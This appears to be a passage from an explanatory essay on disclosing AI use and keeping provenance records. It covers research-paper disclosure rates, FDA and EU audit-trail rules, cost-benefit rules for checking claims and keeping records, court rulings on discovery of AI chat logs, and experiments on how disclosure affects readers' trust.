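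*Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) compared researchers' opinions about disclosing AI use with the disclosure statements in papers at two computer science conferences, EMNLP 2025 and ICLR 2026. Researchers less often thought that authors needed to disclose a use of AI when it had more human involvement. The statements in the papers did not match these expectations. The study also found that disclosure policies gave little guidance on when to disclose or in what detail, and that they had hardly changed since their introduction, although the tools had.

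Very few authors disclose their use of AI. In *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated from changes in vocabulary that the use of language models had reached up to 22% in computer science papers by September 2024. In December 2025, Yongyuan He and Yi Bu reported that 70% of the 5,114 journals they studied had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring disclosure. They examined the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or 0.1%, explicitly disclosed AI use. The use of AI had grown about as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

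The two percentages come from different sets of papers, and the gap between them overstates how many papers broke the rules, because many policies exempt basic language correction and a search can miss an oddly worded statement. But if only one paper in twenty had needed a disclosure, there should have been about 3,750 disclosures, fifty times as many as He and Bu found. Journals can reject, correct or retract a paper, but editors usually have no log that would reveal undisclosed AI use, and detectors are too unreliable on polished text to replace one.

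STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires each submission for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work. The video is some evidence that a person understands the paper, though it doesn't record who wrote it. Like the oral defence Condrey suggests for students, it tests the author, so it works equally well whether or not the author disclosed AI use. But an author could memorise an AI-written script, and a recording doesn't allow follow-up questions.

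### Records in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required audit trails for some electronic records since 1997, when it issued the rule known as 21 CFR Part 11. It applies to records that other FDA rules require a company to keep, such as test results for a batch of tablets. Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that records the date and time whenever an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail for as long as the record itself, and FDA inspectors may review and copy it.

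Under 21 CFR Part 11, the FDA's rule on electronic records, if a technician enters 41.3 milligrams for a tablet and later changes it to 43.1, the audit trail must preserve both figures and the time of the change. Part 11 also requires an electronic signature to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval or authorship. A name on a report's cover doesn't show whether that person wrote, reviewed or approved it.

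In 2003 the FDA announced that it would not normally enforce the audit-trail provision by itself, but would still enforce the underlying duties to keep accurate records. Inspectors can still cite missing or disabled audit trails when they make a company's data untrustworthy. The agency may send a warning letter, refuse to rely on the data or go to court.

The European counterpart is Annex 11 to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice for medicines. It is less strict than the text of Part 11 because it lets the manufacturer decide from a risk assessment whether a system needs an audit trail. But it also requires a documented reason for changing or deleting important data, and regular review of the trails. Without the reason, a reviewer cannot tell from the time and the old and new values whether a technician corrected a typing error or disguised a bad result.

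Neither rule was written with AI agents in mind. Unless a company gives each agent its own account, the trail will attribute an agent's entries to the technician whose login it uses, much as git recorded Ana as the author of the assistant's script. A draft annex on AI, which European regulators published in July 2025, would bar language models from critical manufacturing applications.

### The rules compared

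The table compares the main rules. The last two columns show who can demand to see the record and what can happen to someone who breaks the rule.

| Rule | What must be recorded | By whom | Who may inspect it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Arteaga's policy | AI-written portions, tools, and a certificate that someone checked the citations | Lawyers and self-represented people | The judge and the opponent, in the filing | Fine, bar referral or another sanction |
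| Judge Kang's order | Tools, AI-drafted portions and records of compliance, such as prompts | Lawyers and parties | The judge, on request | The court's general sanctions |
| Florida's amended rule | Nothing about AI; the signature vouches for the authorities | Whoever signs | Anyone who reads the filing | Reprimand, costs, dismissal or another sanction |
| California's SB 574 | A disclosure of AI use; no record of the required citation check | Lawyers | The court | Court sanctions for unverified citations; probably bar discipline for non-disclosure |
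| AI Act, Article 50(4) | A label, or human review and editorial responsibility that the publisher can prove | Organisations that publish AI text on public matters | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | Providers and users of high-risk systems | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
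| ICMJE recommendations | Whether and how the authors used AI | Authors | Editors and readers | Rejection, correction or retraction by the journal |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Time of every entry, change and deletion, with earlier entries preserved | Companies that keep records FDA rules require | FDA inspectors | Warning letter, rejected data or court action |
| EU Annex 11 | Important changes and deletions, with reasons, where the risk justifies a trail | Medicine manufacturers | National medicines inspectors | Possible loss of the certificate or licence to manufacture |

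## What records cost, and when they are worth keeping

Most of these rules require much less than a claim-by-claim record, so a firm like Ana's largely decides for itself how much to keep. The decision is easier if the firm separates the time spent checking a claim from the time spent recording the check. Ben might need ten minutes to find and read section 14, but only thirty seconds to note that he did. A complaint that records take too much time may be about the checking, which the firm owes its readers whether or not it keeps a record.

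### What checking costs

Software can check claims much faster than people can. The students who traced sentences to their sources for TROVE spent nearly six minutes on each sentence, though they had a harder job than Ben, who knows which cell to look at. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a program that tests whether the references in a scientific manuscript support the claims that cite them. Its median run took 634 seconds, and the median manuscript had 60.5 claims, so it needed about ten seconds per claim. At that speed, a report with 400 cited claims would take about 70 minutes. But the program linked only 86% of claims to the right reference, so a person still has to check its results.

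A record can make human checking faster. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) studies whether the numbers in papers written by AI agents match the files behind them. Its annotators saw each number in context, beside the three best-matching entries from those files. Without that list, they would have had to search the files for every number.

An inexpensive check has little value if it misses most errors. *One note in three* (2026), which counts errors in notes that AI drafts for doctors, cites a software company's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians noticed about a quarter of the faulty notes. The company sells automated review software, so that estimate is probably too low. Checkers can also disagree. In *GANDR* (2026), two people with legal training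 judged whether sources supported 148 legal statements and agreed on 88.5% of them.

### What recording costs

Storing the records costs almost nothing. At about four bytes per token, the log of roughly 30 billion tokens behind Lu and colleagues' proof would take up 120 gigabytes, which costs two or three dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Ana's session would fit in a few megabytes.

Typing costs more, because it takes staff time. Audit firms seldom publish how long their documentation takes, but there is evidence from medicine. In a 2016 study, Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 American doctors and found that they spent nearly two hours on electronic records and other desk work for every hour with patients. Some of that work was useful in itself, but a firm that adds ten compulsory fields to every claim should expect a similar drain on staff time. People may also dislike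 being recorded, as some of Humanly's writers did.

The largest cost of keeping a log can come years later, when someone demands it and lawyers have to read it. The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, faced a demand for its employees' conversations with an internal AI tool, which amounted to more than 80,000 log entries. *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) reports the court's estimate that reviewing them for privileged material alone would take over 1,300 hours and cost more than $1 million. That is about a minute and $12.50 per entry, far more than it cost to store them.

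### When to check a claim

A check is worth doing if

$$p \times c \times L > K,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the claim is wrong, $c$ is the share of errors that the check catches, $L$ is the loss if an error goes out, and $K$ is the cost of the check. The table applies the rule to Ana's report. All the numbers are invented, and an hour of staff time costs $60.

| Check | Chance of error | Share caught | Loss | Expected benefit | Cost |
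|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: compare the figure with cell F14 | 2% | 90% | $2,000 | $36 | $3 |
| C2: rerun the script | 20% | 5% | $500,000 | $5,000 | $10 |
| C2: read the script line by line | 20% | 60% | $500,000 | $60,000 | $120 |
| C3: read section 14 | 15% | 90% | $10,000 | $1,350 | $10 |
| C4: Ana rereads her sentence for changes in meaning | 1% | 95% | $1,000 | $9.50 | $1 |

All five checks are worth more than they cost. Even if Ben caught only a quarter of errors, the check on C1 would still be worth $10 and cost $3. The rule is more useful for comparing the two checks on C2. Ben did the one that catches 5% of errors and skipped the one that catches 60%, probably because the one he did was a rerun, which is quick and produces a satisfying match. People can easily estimate how long a check takes and how bad an error would be, but they tend to forget to ask which errors the check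 could find.

The loss should include the harm an error does to the council and its bus passengers as well as to the firm, or the firm will check too little. Lawyers often bear the loss themselves. In the Mississippi case *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, lawyers on both sides cited at least six invented precedents between them, and the judge removed the lawyers from the case and fined them, according to i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026).

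Some claims are not worth checking individually. If a report mentions that the city repainted its buses in 2019, the chance of error might be 1% and the loss from an error $50. A $3 check that catches 90% of errors would then save only 45 cents on average.

### When to keep a record

A record is worth keeping if

$$q \times S > R,$$

where $q$ is the chance that somebody will later have to trace the claim, $S$ is the effort the record would save, and $R$ is the cost of keeping it. Suppose that a full typed record, with the intended meaning, the method, the result and a sign-off, takes ten minutes ($10). A one-line note, such as "Cell F14, copy of March 10, matched by Ben on March 12", takes thirty seconds (50 cents). For simple claims, the note saves almost as much effort as the full record would.

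| Claim | Chance that someone must trace it | Effort saved | Expected saving | Worth keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 5% | $30 | $1.50 | One-line note |
| C2 | 30% | $1,200 | $360 | Full record |
| C3 | 10% | $20 | $2 | One-line note |
| C4 | 10% | $10 | $1 | One line giving Ana's reason |
| Repainted buses | 0.5% | $30 | $0.15 | Nothing typed |

Without C2's record, working out which script ran on which files would take twenty hours. The full record would be worth keeping even if the chance of needing it were 1%, so Ana doesn't need precise estimates.

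Suppose the report has 400 claims: 20 like C2, 120 like C1, 60 like C3, 40 like C4, and 160 background statements like the one about the buses. Full records for everything would take 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours. Following the rule would take 310 minutes, with 200 for the full records and 110 for the notes. The 380 extra full records would cost $3,800 and save about $364 of effort.

Firms can't always tell in advance which claim will cause trouble, so software should log the whole session, which costs almost nothing. People should type notes only for the claims that matter. Ben could also check a random sample of the background statements. Finding no errors in 20 of the 160 would give him only modest reassurance, because up to about 13% of the 160 could still be wrong at 95% confidence.

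The rule undervalues records of events that nobody can reconstruct, such as whether Ben read section 14 in March. If there is a 1% chance that a $20,000 dispute depends on that fact, proof is worth up to $200, and C3 is worth a full record after all. This applies mainly to claims where someone could sue over the care taken.

### Prompts and drafts in litigation

A lawsuit also brings *discovery*, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If Ana had typed "make the cost look affordable", her log would preserve that too. The firm should include the expected cost of such a demand in the cost of keeping the log. With 200 entries, a review cost of $12.50 an entry, as in the Times's case, and a 5% chance of a demand, the expected cost is $125, well below the $360 that C2's record alone is expected to save.

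US law shields two kinds of material from such demands. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and work-product protection covers preparations for a lawsuit. In February 2026 Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, held that neither protected Bradley Heppner's conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used the chatbot to write reports outlining his defence after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the conversations.

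Rakoff explained in *Memorandum* (Rakoff, 2026) why Heppner's conversations with Claude were not privileged. Claude is not a lawyer, and the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties. Heppner was also not seeking legal advice from Claude, which tells users that it can't give any. Sending the reports to his lawyers later did not make them privileged. The work-product doctrine did not apply either, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports and the reports did not reflect their strategy. Rakoff suggested that the conversations might have been privileged if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude, which could then have acted as their agent.

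Other courts have protected chatbot conversations. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal court in Michigan shielded a self-represented plaintiff's AI use, reasoning that AI platforms are "tools, not persons", as Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports. Gregg and Clinton (2026), in *AI Discovery After Heppner*, describe two more cases involving people without lawyers. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado explained that a person without a lawyer is both party and advocate. In *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state court blocked a subpoena asking OpenAI for a defendant's ChatGPT prompts.

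The most direct disagreement with Rakoff came in June, when a Texas business court protected an executive's ChatGPT conversations in *Tate v. Legacy*. It did so because the state's rule covers material prepared "by or for a party", whether or not a lawyer was involved. According to Haynes Boone's *Work Product Protection Can Extend to a Litigant’s AI “Conversations”* (2026), the judge also ordered the executive's side to list every document from the other side that it had shared with ChatGPT. A log of the documents shared would have made that list easy to compile.

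None of these decisions would help much with Ana's March session, because she was writing a report, not preparing for a lawsuit. They would matter if she asked the assistant in June how to answer the city's complaint, which she should do only if her lawyer tells her to.

Ana is better protected by the rule that a demand must be relevant and proportionate to the case. The court refused to make the Times hand over its 80,000 entries partly on those grounds. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang wrote in *Opinion & Order re: NYT ChatExplorer Logs* (Wang, 2025) that the case concerned OpenAI's use of the Times's work, not the Times's use of AI. But in a dispute about how Ana's firm prepared a report, the log is obviously relevant, and a log of one session takes little work to produce.

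The AI provider may hold a second copy that Ana can't control. In the same litigation, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats and API content that it would normally have deleted within 30 days. The obligation ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI still holds some data from April to September 2025, according to its *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). In January 2026 a federal judge upheld an order to hand over 20 million chat logs with users' identities removed, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

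Keeping no records is also risky. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell over a fuel terminal in Connecticut. Its expert witness, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents from those Shell had handed over. The foundation told Shell that nobody had saved the prompts. A magistrate judge ordered it to disclose them anyway, and in November the district judge upheld the order, holding that the prompts were part of "the basis" for her opinions. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) gives December 18 as the deadline for disclosure.

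The foundation cannot produce what doesn't exist, but it could face sanctions if its statement turns out to be untrue (Clark, 2026, *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*). Shell argues that it can't properly cross-examine Oreskes without the prompts. Saving a page of prompts would have avoided most of this dispute.

Before any dispute arises, a sensible firm decides how long to keep its logs, and it applies the same period to flattering and embarrassing ones. Once a lawsuit looks likely, the firm must stop deleting logs. Susskind advises lawyers to mention AI chat histories explicitly when they tell clients what to preserve.

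### How readers react to disclosure

Even without a lawsuit, a writer who discloses AI use may lose readers' trust. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested this across many tasks and kinds of people, including supervisors, subordinates and professors. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people consistently trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). The researchers attribute the loss to reduced *legitimacy*, meaning that people saw the work as less proper. Rewording the disclosure did not prevent the loss, nor did making it mandatory or telling people beforehand that AI was in use.

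Other researchers have mostly found the same. *LLM or Human?* (2026), a study of research summaries, reviews experiments in which identical texts got better ratings when labeled "Human" than when labeled "AI". In one, participants preferred AI-written answers until they learned that AI had written them. The penalty was smaller among people who already thought well of AI.

In the most relevant experiment for provenance records, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026, *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*) gave people news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. The detailed version described which steps used AI, confirmed that a person had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. Six of the 40 participants missed a disclosure, and the researchers excluded them.

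| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust in the article, out of 15 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 9.9 |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Average requests to see the source, per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The drop in trust came from lifestyle articles, while political articles scored almost the same in every condition. The difference in subscriptions between no disclosure and detailed disclosure fell just short of statistical significance. Every participant started with articles that had no disclosure, so fatigue or familiarity with the task could explain some of the changes. The study gives some reason to think that a longer disclosure can backfire, but it is too small to show by how much.

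Of the same 34 participants, 22 preferred the detailed version and 11 the single line, and eight of those 11 suggested a short label that readers could expand. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, adds that a bare label can lead readers to search the text for signs of AI. Readers may also skip a long disclosure, and its presence alone may then reassure them.

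The detailed disclosures in these studies were paragraphs about the production process and did not list the support for each claim. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers trust a document more with a claim-by-claim record than with a bare label, but two results suggest that such a record could help. Prajod and colleagues cite a study in which listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust caused by an AI label, and DraftMarks helped readers understand how a text was produced better than a chat log did. Ana's best choice is probably a one-line disclosure on the cover, with a link to the record for anyone who doubts a claim.

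Lower trust is sometimes appropriate. If nobody has checked C3, the council ought to trust it less, and disclosure should encourage the kind of extra requests for sources seen in Prajod's experiment. Lower trust does harm when a reader marks down a carefully checked report as much as a careless one, because the careful writer then gains nothing by disclosing.

The trust penalty for disclosure gives writers a reason to stay silent. Writers lose even more trust when they are exposed than when they disclose, according to University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI*, but those who stay silent may never be exposed. If exposure reduces trust twice as much as disclosure does, a writer who cares only about reputation gains from disclosing only when the chance of exposure is above 50%. If it reduces trust five times as much, the threshold is 20%. Where detectors are unreliable and nobody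 inspects the logs, the chance is probably much lower, which is consistent with the tiny share of research papers that disclose any AI use.

A mandatory rule doesn't remove the penalty, so without inspection the penalty falls mostly on honest people. Occasional requests for the underlying record would raise the chance of exposure. But a writer worried about exposure might keep no log, so these requests work best where writers must keep one.

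### Who can afford records

The 310 minutes of typing in the 400-claim example cost $310. A consulting firm would hardly notice, but a freelancer who earns $600 for a report would lose about half the fee. The freelancer also has no one like Ben to check the work, and paying someone to check it costs more than recording it.

Legal protection may also depend on which AI service a person can afford. The order to preserve chats covered OpenAI's free users and ordinary subscribers but exempted its enterprise and education customers, and API customers with zero-retention agreements. Rakoff relied partly on a consumer privacy policy, and Haynes Boone thinks that business contracts forbidding training and disclosure might lead to a different result, though no court has decided that. In *Morgan*, the court protected a self-represented plaintiff's preparations but barred both sides from putting confidential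 material into AI tools unless the provider's contract forbids training on it (Smith, 2026, *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point*). People on cheap personal plans are the least likely to have such a contract.

*Work Product Is Not for Sale* (Reyes, 2026) describes a Dallas taqueria owner whose cook slips on a wet floor. The owner's lawyer handles leases, not lawsuits, so that night the owner describes the accident to ChatGPT and gets a summary and a list of questions for counsel. Under Texas's rule, the conversation may be protected if the owner was preparing for a lawsuit. Under Rakoff's reading of federal law, it probably would not be, whereas a large company could have had one of its own lawyers direct the same work.

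Once records are common, people without them may look as if they have something to hide. A log could be missing because of deception, an old computer, a free account that deletes its history, or a writer who didn't know anyone would ask for it. Clients and courts can reduce this unfairness by saying, before the work begins, what minimum records they expect. For a report like Ana's, that could be a saved copy of each source, the exact prompts for any calculation, and a one-line note for each important claim. The writer could email the file's hash to the client with the report, which gives an outsider a dated copy for free. A freelancer could keep these records with a text editor, and they would answer most of the questions a client is likely to ask.
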